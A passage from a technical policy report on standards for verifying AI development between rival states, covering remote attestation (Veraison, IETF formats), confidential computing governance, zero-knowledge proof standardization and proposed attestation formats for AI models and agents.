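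Step 6 also needs care. Oracle (2025), which wrote a Veraison plug-in for AMD's SEV-SNP, showed a result with the overall status "affirming". That status summarized a trustworthiness vector with eight entries. The entries for the hardware and for the protection of running memory had the value 2, which is a pass. The other six, including those for executable programs and the file system, had the value 0, which means that the Verifier made no claim. An inspecting party that read only the overall status would know that the server was a genuine TEE, but would know nothing about the serving program or the model.

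### Veraison's hardware coverage

In September 2025, the services accepted Evidence in two of Arm's formats, PSA and CCA, and from Trusted Platform Modules. *Introduction to Project Veraison*, by the Arm engineer Deshpande, gives a longer list, with some of the work still in progress. It adds AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and DICE (a Trusted Computing Group scheme for small devices). Neither list includes a GPU.

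Veraison's developers have also worked on the supply of reference values, which each chip maker currently provides through its own online service and in its own data format. At an IETF hackathon in 2025, a team got Veraison to fetch such material from NVIDIA's and AMD's services, using plug-ins that the IETF's slides label experimental. The queries used CoSERV, the IETF's draft query format. An inspecting party could use the plug-ins to obtain the values for an NVIDIA GPU, but it would still need code to read and evaluate the GPU's Evidence.

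A server with several GPUs is even harder to attest. Deshpande (2026), in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads*, uses model training as his example. The pieces of Evidence come in different formats, and often no single authority is responsible for the whole. He asks how to bind the pieces together, how to establish that a given workload may run on a given platform, and who owns the appraisal policy.

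Deshpande doubts that any one organization has the knowledge and money to judge every component, so he proposes using several Verifiers. In a hierarchy, a lead Verifier sends each piece of Evidence to a Verifier that can evaluate it, then combines the results. In a cascade, each Verifier adds its finding and passes the Evidence along. Veraison's developers are building a lead Verifier, but as of February 2026 the IETF had not adopted the draft it is based on. Current result formats also need changes before they can express how the components fit together.

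This design is sensible for commercial users but awkward for an inspection. NVIDIA is the organization most likely to run a Verifier for its own GPUs, and the inspecting party would then depend on the manufacturer's verdict.

Veraison is also not yet ready for daily use. The project describes its reference implementations as a basis for real deployments, not as production software, and warns that its simplest installation isn't hardened and cannot handle heavy traffic. The engineering organization Linaro has built a public service from Veraison's components. Arm's *Use the verification service* calls the service experimental and says it checks tokens from emulated Arm platforms, not physical chips.

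The unfinished IETF formats add to the work. At a hackathon in July (IETF, 2026), developers had to rebuild every part of a Veraison demonstration after incompatible changes to the format profiles for Arm's chips. They got it working again, but reported that Veraison's server code still needed updating to match changes in two libraries it depends on. A regime that adopted Veraison today would need its own programmers to handle such changes.

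### The condition of the projects

The consortium reviews its projects every year, and the 2026 reviews show that some are much healthier than others. The consortium says that dstack is its newest and most popular project, and that activity on its code roughly doubled in a year. Open Enclave has had 225 contributors, receives about 65 code changes a week, and has a new release every six months. Coconut SVSM began monthly development releases in 2025 and reports more activity from a broad set of companies. SPDM-RS now fully supports version 1.4 of DMTF's protocol, including algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and its developers have checked that it works with DMTF's own implementation.

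Enarx looks more fragile. Its review listed one maintainer and invited new collaborators, although companies still ask about its approach. Gramine reports wide use in production but is also looking for contributors and sponsors.

In June 2026 the consortium reported that it had moved Keystone to emeritus status, which ends active work but allows a later revival. Keystone was a project to build TEEs on RISC-V, an open processor design, and to publish how they worked. It was never close to protecting a large AI cluster, but its suspension is still a loss for AI verification. Rival states have good reason to distrust protected hardware they cannot examine, and Keystone was the consortium's most direct attempt to make such hardware open to inspection.

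Veraison needs help too. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), the technical council said it had set aside money for Veraison's programme management in 2026, but might have to reconsider because the governing board had since approved a smaller budget. By October 2026 Veraison was asking for support with infrastructure, project management and mentorship. Intel's Mona Vij had asked for money to bring the TDX version of Gramine to production maturity, and the board was considering the requests. A government that wanted to use Veraison could probably improve the project's prospects cheaply by paying for a few engineers.

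The consortium also funds some outside research. Its *$91,000 in Grants* announces two awards of $45,500 each. Researchers at Durham University will study whether timing or power measurements reveal users' prompts when a language model runs on a protected GPU. At Indiana University, Chenghong Wang is developing Deko, a system that would let outsiders verify which inputs went into a dataset and which policies applied to it. Checking compliance with a rule about training data would require this information, which a digest of the finished dataset can't provide.

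### Three levels of confidential computing

An operator can truthfully say it uses confidential hardware and still prove nothing to an inspector. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of adoption. The last column of the table below applies them to the server that runs model M.

| Level | What the operator does | What an inspecting party could learn |
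|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves its software into a confidential virtual machine, without attestation | Nothing |
| 2 | Has a Verifier check the virtual machine before it receives keys or data | Which hardware and virtual machine image are in use, but not which program or model |
| 3 | Also measures the application, and blocks logins and all unnecessary programs | Which program started, and which model, if the measurements cover the weights |

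The consortium says level 1 does not meet its definition of confidential computing, because nobody checks the protection. Level 2 would be enough for many companies, but virtual machines running different applications can share the same measurements. An administrator may also be able to log in and change the software after the check. A regime for verifying which model is running would therefore need level 3, which the consortium calls the baseline for full adoption.

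Level 3 restricts logging and the other data that a machine reports about its own operation. This reduces leaks, but it is a particular problem for inspections because detecting undeclared work depends on such records. The parties would have to agree on a log detailed enough to expose a hidden training run without revealing trade secrets, and then include the logging program in the measured software. Even then, attestation will not reveal an attack that happens after launch, though a Verifier can reject the flawed version of the software once somebody has reported the flaw.

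### Clean rooms for tests that neither side may see

By June 2026, the technical council had approved a blueprint for a clean room, a protected environment in which parties that don't trust each other can combine data and receive only agreed results. Mingshen Sun of TikTok and Rene Kolga of Google wrote it for commercial collaboration, but the arrangement closely resembles Scher and Thiergart's proposal for running an inspector's secret test on a developer's secret model.

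ManaTEE, a consortium project that TikTok has presented, shows how such a test could work. Developers write and debug their code on synthetic data, then run it on the real data inside a TEE. An inspector could likewise develop a dangerous-capability test on a publicly available model and run only the finished version on the AI developer's weights.

The hardware would stop the host from looking inside, but it wouldn't stop the approved code from leaking secrets. For example, an inspector's program could hide parts of the weights in the scores it reports, so the developer would want to read the program or strictly limit the size of its output. When the council reviewed the blueprint in May, it discussed how to explain trust in the clean room's logic as well as in its infrastructure. Rival states may well find it harder to agree on the logic than on the infrastructure.

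Another blueprint, on attestation and key release, was at an early stage in May. It is meant to cover how to present an attestation policy and how to guard against replayed Evidence. It could give negotiators a starting point for the appraisal rules that the IETF leaves out.

### Who governs the Verifier?

The Confidential Computing Consortium has published three governance patterns, which are short sets of rules for organizations that run confidential computing. *Verifier Governance* (2025) is the most useful of them for a regime. It compares compromising a Verifier to compromising a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites.

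The pattern separates three roles. A system operator owns the machine the Verifier runs on, a Verifier service runs the software, and a tenant sets the appraisal policy and holds the keys that sign results. The service must run the expected code, apply each tenant's latest policy and keep tenants isolated from one another. It must also keep tamper-evident logs that record changes to policies and keys, who approved each change, and which policy was behind each decision. If two governments disagreed about why a server with firmware version 11 had failed appraisal, the log would show which minimum version applied that day and who had set it.

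However, the Attester and the Relying Party in this pattern usually belong to the same tenant, as when a bank checks its own rented servers. In an inspection they are adversaries, and whichever side was the tenant would control the policy. The inspecting party could change it to fail an honest operator, or the operator could use it to approve anything. The two sides could share the role by requiring both signatures for every policy change, but the pattern has no rules for joint control.

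The consortium does address the risk that a cloud provider runs the Verifier and acts maliciously, in which case customers may not be fully protected against that provider. It suggests using a separate Verifier that is isolated from the provider, using a decentralized one, or continuously auditing the provider's Verifier. Sweden's data protection authority took a related view when it examined the use of TEEs for data from Volvo's trucks. According to the consortium, the authority concluded that an infrastructure provider is not legally a controller of the data if its customer keeps control of attestation and the encryption keys.

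A Verifier's reliability matters more in an inspection than in ordinary business. Under the pattern, a Verifier should be more available than the applications that depend on it. Under the IETF's default, a server without a passing result counts as non-compliant, so a Verifier outage could make every honest operator appear non-compliant.

Software updates could also cause false alarms. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) warns that if the Verifier's policy changes partway through an upgrade, servers still running the old version will fail verification. Accepting both versions for a while avoids this, but the consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) identifies the opposite risk, that a Verifier keeps accepting old code with known flaws. An agreement would need a fixed overlap period for each update, short enough that an operator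 couldn't deliberately keep a vulnerable version in service.

### The missing guidance on AI

Mark Novak of JPMorgan Chase told the technical council in 2026 that the bank was using the patterns to develop its internal controls. A fourth pattern, on gateways that relay traffic, was under review in June.

The same group plans patterns for confidential AI training and inference, but it has too few contributors. Novak asked for help with these patterns in particular, and the council considered moving some of the group's work into the council's regular meetings. The consortium has made more progress on AI agents. By October it had finished a white paper on protecting them and planned to follow it with a reference architecture.

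Commercial demand probably explains the difference, since companies are deploying agents now and few customers need to prove to a rival how they trained a model. The consortium does know about the other use, since its executive director, Mike Bursell, described a San Francisco workshop on verifying AI development in its May 2026 newsletter. Participants there discussed using confidential computing for audits. Governments or safety institutes that want guidance on that use could contribute to the patterns, since the group is already asking for people from regulated industries.

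## How far has the standardization of zero-knowledge proofs got?

Zero-knowledge proofs are further from a stable standard than remote attestation is. In January 2026, ZKProof listed four working groups created since 2024 and no approved specification. The two most mature drafts from this work are now with the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), part of the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart. One draft covers simple proofs about keys and other small secrets, and the other covers a component that nearly all practical proofs need. A proof about a long computation, such as a run of a neural network, needs several more components, most of which have no agreed specification.

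### The modules of a zk-SNARK

A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof for general computations, which the prover can send as a single message. Engineers build it from modules and can, in principle, replace one without redesigning the others. ZKProof arranges five modules in sequence and hopes to see separate specifications for them.

The first is a constraint system, a language for writing a computation as a set of equations that must all hold. Suppose a prover wants to show that she knows a number x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35. (The answer is 3, so there isn't much to hide, but the method also works for harder secrets.) If each row may contain only one multiplication or addition, the equation takes four rows:

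| Row | Operation | Left input | Right input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | Multiply | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | Add | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | Add | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The operations, the 5 and the 35 are public, and the prover keeps the other numbers secret. Every row has to be correct. Both inputs of row 1 and the right inputs of rows 2 and 3 must also be the same x, and each output must be the next row's left input. Without these "copy constraints", a prover who didn't know x could fill the first three rows with zeros and write 30 + 5 = 35 in the fourth.

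The second module, an optimiser, makes the table smaller. Here it could merge rows 3 and 4 into one rule that adds the two inputs and 5.

A checker could simply read the table, but that would reveal x and take about as long as the computation itself. An interactive oracle proof turns the columns into polynomials instead. The prover finds a polynomial L(X) that equals 3, 9, 27 and 30 (the left inputs) at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4. She does the same for the right inputs, R(X), and the outputs, O(X). A public polynomial S(X) equals 1 at the multiplication rows and 0 at the addition rows. She then combines them:

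P(X) = S(X)·L(X)·R(X) + (1 − S(X))·(L(X) + R(X)) − O(X)

At X = 1 this gives 3·3 − 9 = 0, and at X = 3 it gives 27 + 3 − 30 = 0. P is zero at all four points exactly when all four rows are correct. In that case P is a multiple of Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4), so a polynomial H exists for which

P(X) = H(X)·Z(X)

The proof verifier picks a random number r, asks for the values of L, R, O and H at r, and checks the equation at that one point. If any row is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 9, and they can agree at no more than nine points. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, so there are p possible values of r:

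chance that a wrong table passes ≤ 9/p

For a table of n rows, the bound is 3(n − 1)/p. With p around 2²⁵⁵, a common size, this is negligible even for billions of rows. Similar checks on polynomials enforce the copy constraints.

This works only if the prover has fixed her polynomials before she learns r. The "oracle" is an imaginary device that stores the polynomials and answers queries about them correctly. Real systems replace it with a polynomial commitment, which *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (Lai, 2025) divides into four functions. "Setup" generates public parameters, and "commit" turns a polynomial into a short string that binds the prover to it. "Open" produces the polynomial's value at r and evidence that the value is right, and "verify" checks that evidence.

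Some polynomial commitment schemes need a trusted setup, in which whoever generates the parameters has to destroy the secret randomness behind them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Rival states would presumably insist on a scheme with a transparent setup, which has no such secret. Lai notes that many protocols use commitments that don't hide the polynomial, and leave the calling program to mask it first. A programmer who overlooked this step could leak secrets while still producing valid proofs.

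In the protocol described so far, the prover and the proof verifier have to exchange messages, and an outsider can't be sure that r was random. The Fiat–Shamir transformation solves both problems by having the prover calculate r as a hash of the statement and her commitments. Anyone who checks the proof recalculates the hash. An AI developer could therefore send the same proof to several inspectors.

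However, Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, warn that it is "notoriously easy" to get this step wrong, and cite several critical bugs. In the example above, if a programmer left the commitment to H out of the hash, the prover could find out r first and then choose an H with H(r) = P(r)/Z(r), so a table full of wrong numbers would pass.

### ZKProof's route to a specification

ZKProof had no formal process for standards until it formed a Standards Committee in 2023. The route that the committee designed has six steps, according to ZKProof:

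1. A team submits an abstract of up to 350 words with a timetable and a list of planned extras, such as test vectors. If the committee approves it, the team becomes a working group.
2. The group writes a proposal that is as close as possible to a complete specification and presents it in a recorded talk at a public event.
3. The group waits at least 90 days for feedback. It then submits a revised draft, with a table that lists every comment and how the group dealt with it.
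4. Once the committee accepts the draft, it and the group issue an official call for comments, which stays open for at least another 90 days.
5. The group revises the text again and asks the committee to approve it. The committee can instead send the group back to an earlier step.
6. ZKProof publishes the approved specification under a licence that allows anyone to reuse it, and puts any accompanying code under a permissive open-source licence.

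The two comment periods take about six months. ZKProof's example timetable allows 18 months for the initial draft, so a group following it would need at least two years, plus any wait for a suitable workshop. Since the oldest of the current groups dates from 2024, the lack of an approved specification in January 2026 does not prove that the process has failed. ZKProof says the process is at an early stage and expects to adapt it.

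The process has two weaknesses for a verification regime. It encourages but doesn't require a reference implementation and test vectors, so an approved specification might come with no means of testing software against it. Updates are also slow, because ZKProof can shorten the review periods for a new version only to 30 days each. If an inspecting party learned of a way to forge proofs, it couldn't safely accept new proofs for a month while it waited for a corrected specification, so a regime would need its own emergency procedure.

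### What the working groups have published

The table shows how the working groups correspond to the modules.

| Module | ZKProof working group | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint system | Plonkish Constraint System | A public repository for a specification in progress |
| Optimiser | None | None |
| Interactive oracle proof | None | Background material in the Community Reference |
| Polynomial commitment | Oracle Compilers, for the interface only | An individual draft by Lai |
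| Fiat–Shamir transformation | Fiat–Shamir Compiler | A draft, now with the CFRG |
| None (separate, simpler proofs) | Sigma Protocols | A public repository and a draft, now with the CFRG |

The Plonkish group is specifying the constraint system of Halo 2, an existing proof system. The constraint system uses tables like the one above, with more flexible rules. The group also plans to write out constraints for common cryptographic functions, including the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions and several signature schemes. These constraints could be useful to an inspecting party even if nobody standardized the rest. A proof about model M has to refer to M's registered digest, and one way to do this is to prove, inside the same table, that the secret weights hash to that digest.

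The Oracle Compilers group wants to define how an interactive oracle proof connects to a commitment scheme. It doesn't plan to specify the commitment schemes themselves, because ZKProof envisages a separate working group for each one. In January, ZKProof had not yet created any of those groups. The Oracle Compilers group's page gave a contact address but no repository, and the Fiat–Shamir group's page gave neither.

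Lai's draft of May 2025 fills only part of that gap. It defines the four functions in some detail and sketches one concrete scheme, Ligero. In Ligero, the prover arranges the polynomial's coefficients in a grid, adds redundancy to each row and hashes the columns. The proof verifier then inspects a few columns at random. Lai marks the concrete schemes as work in progress, and the section on security is empty. The abstract refers to test vectors and reference implementations in an appendix, but this version has no appendix.

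ZKProof describes working groups for the optimiser and the interactive oracle proof only as "conceivable". It also acknowledges that someone must consider how to combine the modules, but none of the four groups has that task. This omission is serious because secure modules can still combine into an insecure proof. In the earlier example, every module does its own job correctly, but the proof is insecure because a commitment is missing.

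An earlier round of work made even less progress. Between 2019 and 2021, ZKProof set up five working groups, none of which went through a formal standardization process. One of them, zkInterface, tried to make the programs people use to write statements compatible with the programs that prove them. An inspecting party could have used this to write a statement once and let each developer prove it with a different tool. The group's papers and notes remain available as reference material.

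ZKProof's Community Reference, which explains the theory and terminology, has also stalled. A talk in May 2020 was titled "Towards Version 1.0 of the ZKProof Community Reference", yet ZKProof still points readers to version 0.3. NIST helped develop the reference, but it now describes its collaboration with ZKProof as past and dates it to 2019–2024. ZKProof has therefore lost a close link to an influential agency, although its groups can still submit specifications when NIST asks for proposals.

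### Proofs about keys in the Crypto Forum

Sigma protocols are much simpler than zk-SNARKs. They date from 1991, when Claus Schnorr published a way to prove knowledge of a secret key. The key is a number x, and the matching public key is X = x·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. (Points on such a curve can be added together, so x·G means adding G to itself x times.) Going from x to X is easy, but no known method for ordinary computers can recover x from X in a reasonable time. The proof has three messages:

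1. The prover picks a random number k and sends K = k·G.
2. The proof verifier sends a random number c.
3. The prover sends s = k + c·x.

The proof verifier accepts if

s·G = K + c·X

An honest prover always passes, because s·G = k·G + c·x·G. If a prover could answer two different challenges, c and c′, for the same K, anyone could calculate x = (s − s′)/(c − c′) from her answers, so she must know x. The exchange reveals nothing about x, because a forger can produce one that looks just like it by choosing s and c first and then computing K = s·G − c·X. The forger can't do this when somebody else picks c after seeing K. A prover must never reuse k, because anyone could then calculate her key, x, with the same formula.

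*Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) extends this method to any system of equations in which the secrets are only multiplied by known points and the results added. The draft covers proofs about encrypted values, proofs about commitments to hidden numbers, and proofs that a hidden number lies in a certain range. It lets a prover show that several such statements are all true, but does not cover proofs that at least one is true.

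A chip could prove that it holds a key by signing a nonce, as it does in ordinary attestation. Sigma protocols are more useful when the values being checked are secret. For example, an operator could commit to the monthly chip-hours of each of its clusters and prove that the total is below an agreed limit, without revealing any of the figures. Inspectors would still need meters or attested logs to tie the commitments to real machines, because the proof would not show that the figures were true.

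The draft requires software to list every element of a statement separately. Orrù and Yun give the example of a proof that a ciphertext decrypts to a message M, in which M and part of the ciphertext are added together. If the software recorded only the sum, the same proof would be valid for any other pair with that sum, and a dishonest party could substitute a different message afterwards. With ordinary numbers in place of curve points, a proof made for 4 + 6 would also pass for 7 + 3.

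Nearly 60 of the draft's 97 pages contain test vectors, and more than half of those pages contain adversarial ones, which test how software handles bad proofs. Two governments could each write a verifier from the draft and compare their results on the same data. Of the zero-knowledge material that ZKProof's groups have started, the draft comes closest to what an agreement between rivals would need.

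The companion draft on the Fiat–Shamir transformation had reached version 04 by 2 November 2026. It specifies how software feeds the prover's messages into the hash function, turns the hash output into challenges, and stores the finished proof. It also includes test vectors. The CFRG's draft replaced an earlier version, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2025), which had ZKProof's name in its file name.

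The new version goes beyond Sigma protocols in two ways. Its worked example is sumcheck, a many-round protocol that several general proof systems use, and it allows for hash functions that take little computation to recompute inside another proof. Every proof also incorporates a 32-byte session identifier that names the application. An inspecting party could probably include a fresh random value in this identifier, as a Verifier does with a nonce, so that an operator couldn't pass off an old proof as new.

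Both are active research-group documents intended to become informational RFCs. They still have to go through the group's last call and further reviews. In July 2026, CFRG had several other drafts at those stages, including CPace, which lets two computers that share a password agree on an encryption key. An informational RFC from a research group is not formally an IETF standard, but in cryptography this matters less than it may seem. TLS 1.3, for example, uses elliptic curves defined in a CFRG document of the same status.

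Small proofs of this kind are already in use. Orrù and Yun point out that earlier RFCs on anonymous tokens and verifiable random functions rely on a close relative of Schnorr's proof. Another draft, which CFRG listed at version 10 in January 2026, defines BBS signatures. Someone who holds a BBS-signed list of facts can reveal some of them and prove that the signature covers the whole list. If an accreditation body signed 20 facts about a data centre, the operator could show an inspector the three that a rule refers to and keep the location private.

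### Longfellow and the demand for quantum-safe proofs

A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) behind Schnorr's proof by calculating x from X. In *libZK*, a July presentation to the CFRG, Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) argue that "Deploying (new) ECC crypto in 2026 is not responsible." They propose Longfellow, a proof scheme whose security depends only on the SHA-256 hash function.

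Longfellow is also more general. *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026) defines a scheme in which the prover shows that she knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = 0, where C is any circuit and x is public. The earlier example fits this form with C(x, w) = w³ + w + 5 − x, x = 35 and w = 3. The scheme uses sumcheck to verify the circuit and Ligero to keep the secrets hidden.

Longfellow is designed for credentials. A typical proof shows that the prover holds a document with a valid government signature that gives her age as over 18. On an Apple M4 computer, Frigo and colleagues needed 16.7 milliseconds to prove possession of one ordinary elliptic-curve signature and 10.3 milliseconds to check the proof. For a signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's new quantum-resistant schemes, creating the proof took 858 milliseconds, about 50 times as long. The European Union's age-verification project plans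 to include Longfellow as an experimental feature, and a second team has written a compatible implementation.

Frigo and colleagues say that Longfellow offers the best balance of proof size and computation for circuits of 10,000 to 50 million gates (single operations). Current AI models need far larger circuits. A language model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token (word fragment) it produces, 140 times the top of this range.

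The proposal has made slow progress as a standard. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (CFRG, 2025), the debate on adoption included a suggestion to set Longfellow aside until an IETF protocol explicitly needed it. One participant replied that an abstract framework for different proof systems might be valuable. The submitted version of *The Longfellow Zero-knowledge Scheme* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) expired in March 2026. Frigo and shelat posted a new version in July, still as an individual submission.

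The same test would be hard for AI verification to pass, because no IETF protocol needs proofs about model training. Advocates of such proofs would first have to create a protocol that does, or find another body. According to the July presentation, Frigo and colleagues plan to split their text into a general scheme, a document on parameters and a document on circuits, but they have not yet found a home for the circuits. This matters for AI verification because the circuit contains the claim to be proved. Parties to a regime who agreed on the proof system but not the circuit would not have agreed on what to prove.

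### What ISO/IEC and NIST have to offer

One international standard on zero-knowledge proofs exists. ISO/IEC 27565, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in February, gives guidelines on using the proofs to protect personal data. It describes functional requirements, such as disclosing no more than necessary, and business examples including age checks, auctions and central bank digital currencies. It does not specify a proof system and has no normative references, which are other standards a reader must follow to comply. Two companies could therefore both follow it and still be unable to read each other's proofs.

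Treaty drafters should also be careful with the vocabulary of ISO/IEC, which defines a "verifier" as the entity that relies on a proof. That is closer to the IETF's Relying Party than to its Verifier, so an agreement that borrowed terms from both bodies without redefining them could give "verifier" two meanings. ISO/IEC also defines a trusted execution environment as an aspect of a mobile device.

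In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit advanced cryptographic systems. Its main subject is threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key among several parties so that none of them ever holds all of it. Category S6 covers zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge, in which the prover shows that she knows a secret connected to some public value. NIST's example is proving knowledge of the two secret prime numbers whose product is a public RSA key.

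The category admits general-purpose zk-SNARKs, but every team must demonstrate its system on a statement related to another category of the call, such as a proof that someone holds a valid signature. A team with a general system should put the constraints in a separate file, so that a user can change the statement by changing the file. An AI researcher could then write a file that specifies a statement about a model. But NIST would not have asked anyone to test the system on such a statement, and a system that performs well on signatures may be useless for a computation many thousands of times larger.

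Each submission must contain a technical specification, an open-source reference implementation, a report on measured performance and notes on patents. ZKProof's process guarantees less of what a regime needs. According to NIST, 5 of the 60 previews presented by October 2026 include category S6: Schmivitz, SmallWood, Zama, LaZer and ark-pq. Of these, only Zama's indicates that patents may apply.

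LaZer is a highly specialized entry. It proves statements about lattices, the mathematical structures behind many quantum-resistant schemes, without first turning them into a circuit. The abstract in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026) presents this as its defining advantage, because the proof then needs no security assumptions beyond those of the scheme it is about. This approach also makes LaZer a poor match for computations unrelated to lattices.

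According to Brandão and Peralta, the call will lead to a public collection of reference material, followed by a NIST report in about 2027. It will not produce a standard, but the report will characterize the submissions and may recommend a more focused process. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October 2026, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the last round of previews, which ended on 13 October. If NIST decided to standardize a general proof system, the work would therefore start in 2027 at the earliest and would probably take several more years to finish.

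### Which proofs are close to a stable standard?

Simple proofs about keys, commitments and credentials are close to being standardized. The mathematics is 35 years old, one short specification covers a wide range of statements, and independent programmers can check their work against published test vectors. A negotiator could reasonably plan around the Sigma-protocol and Fiat–Shamir drafts now, while expecting some details to change before publication. The greater risk is that the elliptic-curve proofs in these drafts may not stay secure for long enough. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035, and an arms-control agreement might well last longer than that. Longfellow or one of the NIST submissions could eventually replace the elliptic-curve proofs, but none of them is as close to being standardized.

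Standards for general computation are much further away, and those for neural networks further still, partly from lack of effort but also because researchers haven't settled on a design. The topics at ZKProof's May 2026 workshop included proofs based on lattices, hash functions or elliptic-curve pairings, as well as virtual machines that prove the execution of ordinary programs. These approaches differ in speed, proof size and resistance to quantum computers, and standardizing one today could commit a verification regime to a system that is obsolete within a few years.

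A regime that needed general proofs before then would have to pick an existing library and treat one version of its code as the specification. Each government could still write its own proof verifier, but only by reproducing what the library does. If the library contained a mistake, both governments would probably copy it, and they would have no independent text to check the code against.

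## Can these formats state a claim about training or about a model?

The formats can already carry such a claim, but no standard defines what it would mean. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a container for signed claims, and anyone may add new ones. A developer could define a field called "training operations", enter 6 × 10²⁴ and sign the token. Any compliant program could then check the signature and read the number, but this wouldn't establish whether the number included abandoned training runs or whether anyone had measured it.

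Registering a field doesn't settle its meaning either. In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) ask IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of technical names and numbers, to list 13 claims about AI. They ask for a model's digest to be described as "Model weights hash". This entry would stop two vendors from using the same number for different fields, but it wouldn't specify which file to hash.

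Early versions of the RATS working group's EAT had a field in which a device reported its own security level. According to *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), the group removed the field before publication because a device's claim about its own security level proves nothing. A figure that a developer reports for its own training run has the same weakness.

### Four proposals from 2026

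The profile by Messous and colleagues at Huawei describes AI agents, software that uses a model to plan and act with little supervision. Tsyrulnikov's receipt covers one inference, a single request to a model and its answer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to the model's output. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) defines a record of the policy, hardware and tools with which an agent ran. Sharif uses his own format, and the other three build on the EAT.

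| Proposal | What it hashes | Who signs | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAT profile for AI agents | Model file, computational graph, rules on input | The hardware platform, with separate signatures possible for the agent's operator and each model's owner | Detailed training records, rules for partial failures |
| Attested Inference Receipt | Model files, request, response, the platform's attestation report | The program that runs the model | Judging the platform's report, GPU attestation, proof that no receipts are missing |
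| Lifecycle records | Training documents, weights, quantized weights, prompts, outputs | The model's provider | Watermarks and tests of behaviour |
| TRACE | Weights, policy, list of tool calls, build record | Not identified in the published sample | Most of its components, which come from existing standards |

All four identify a model by a digest of its weights, but they calculate the digest differently. Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the stored model file. Tsyrulnikov allows three methods: hashing a single file, several files joined in order of their names, or a list of each file's hash. Sharif hashes the arrays of weights in a "canonical order" that his draft doesn't specify, or builds a tree of hashes with one branch per layer. The TRACE sample just gives a SHA-256 digest. Two honest records about model M might therefore never match, and an inspecting party without the weights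 couldn't tell whether the records used different methods or described different models.

Many of the other fields are only labels. In the Huawei profile, the training dataset is a text identifier, and the data's region of origin is a list of country codes. The profile also has a number for differential privacy, a measure of how much a trained model could reveal about any one record in its data. Messous and colleagues write that the claims in their draft, unlike those in the expired draft *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, are measurable and cryptographically verifiable. That is true of the digests, but a signature on a label shows only who wrote it.

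### How much is each signature worth?

Tsyrulnikov sorts the receipt's 18 claims by how an outsider could confirm them. Two can be checked against the platform's attestation report, and four by someone who already has the matching data, such as the original request. For the other 12, an outsider has to trust the program's output. These include the running time and peak memory use, the closest the receipt comes to measuring computation.

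The Huawei profile deals with part of this problem by having each layer report on the one above it, so an agent doesn't attest to its own model. It also lets different owners sign different parts, which a hierarchy of Verifiers would evaluate. However, an agent's operator often reaches a model through a cloud service and never has the weights. The operator then supplies only an identifier, which the Verifier compares with an Endorsement from the model's provider.

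In Sharif's scheme, each record contains a hash of the one before it, so a provider can't quietly replace the training record later. The chain doesn't show that the listed data produced the listed weights, though Sharif calls it an unbroken chain of evidence. A provider could sign a list of harmless documents, then sign weights it had trained on something else, and every hash and signature would still be valid. The only hardware report in the chain comes at deployment, after training is over.

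TRACE records end with a Verifier's verdict and a link to the policy behind it. Both would help in a dispute over an agent's behaviour, but none of the fields in the sample record concerns training.

### Has anyone adopted the proposals?

No IETF group appears to have adopted any of the three Internet-Drafts. A working group that adopts a draft gives it a new name beginning with "draft-ietf", and all three still have their authors' names in place of "ietf". The Huawei profile passed its expiry date on 27 August 2026 and is missing from the IETF's 18 November directory of current drafts. Sharif's draft was due to expire on 2 October. Tsyrulnikov's is valid until 6 January 2027, and its intended status is only informational.

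The IETF's *Internet-Drafts submitted during the last 7 days* (2026) includes a new individual draft, dated 15 November, on attesting how a server loads and runs an AI model. It also lists RATS drafts on geographic results and on proof of a device's environment as working group documents. RATS is therefore still taking on new subjects, and it could take on an AI format that had enough support.

TRACE has stronger backing. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for the specification and that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), all mentions of the coalition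 later disappeared from the Linux Foundation's and OPAQUE's statements, so it is unclear who the host is.

The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software in ten weeks. Automated systems download packages too, so this isn't a count of users. *TRACE v0.1* is a developer preview that may change in ways that break existing software, and the format it uses for verdicts is still an IETF draft.

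### A training limit of 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that an agreement requires developers to train each model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Model M has N = 10¹¹ parameters, and its developer trained it on D = 10¹³ tokens. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴

Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. By this estimate, M is 40 per cent below the limit.

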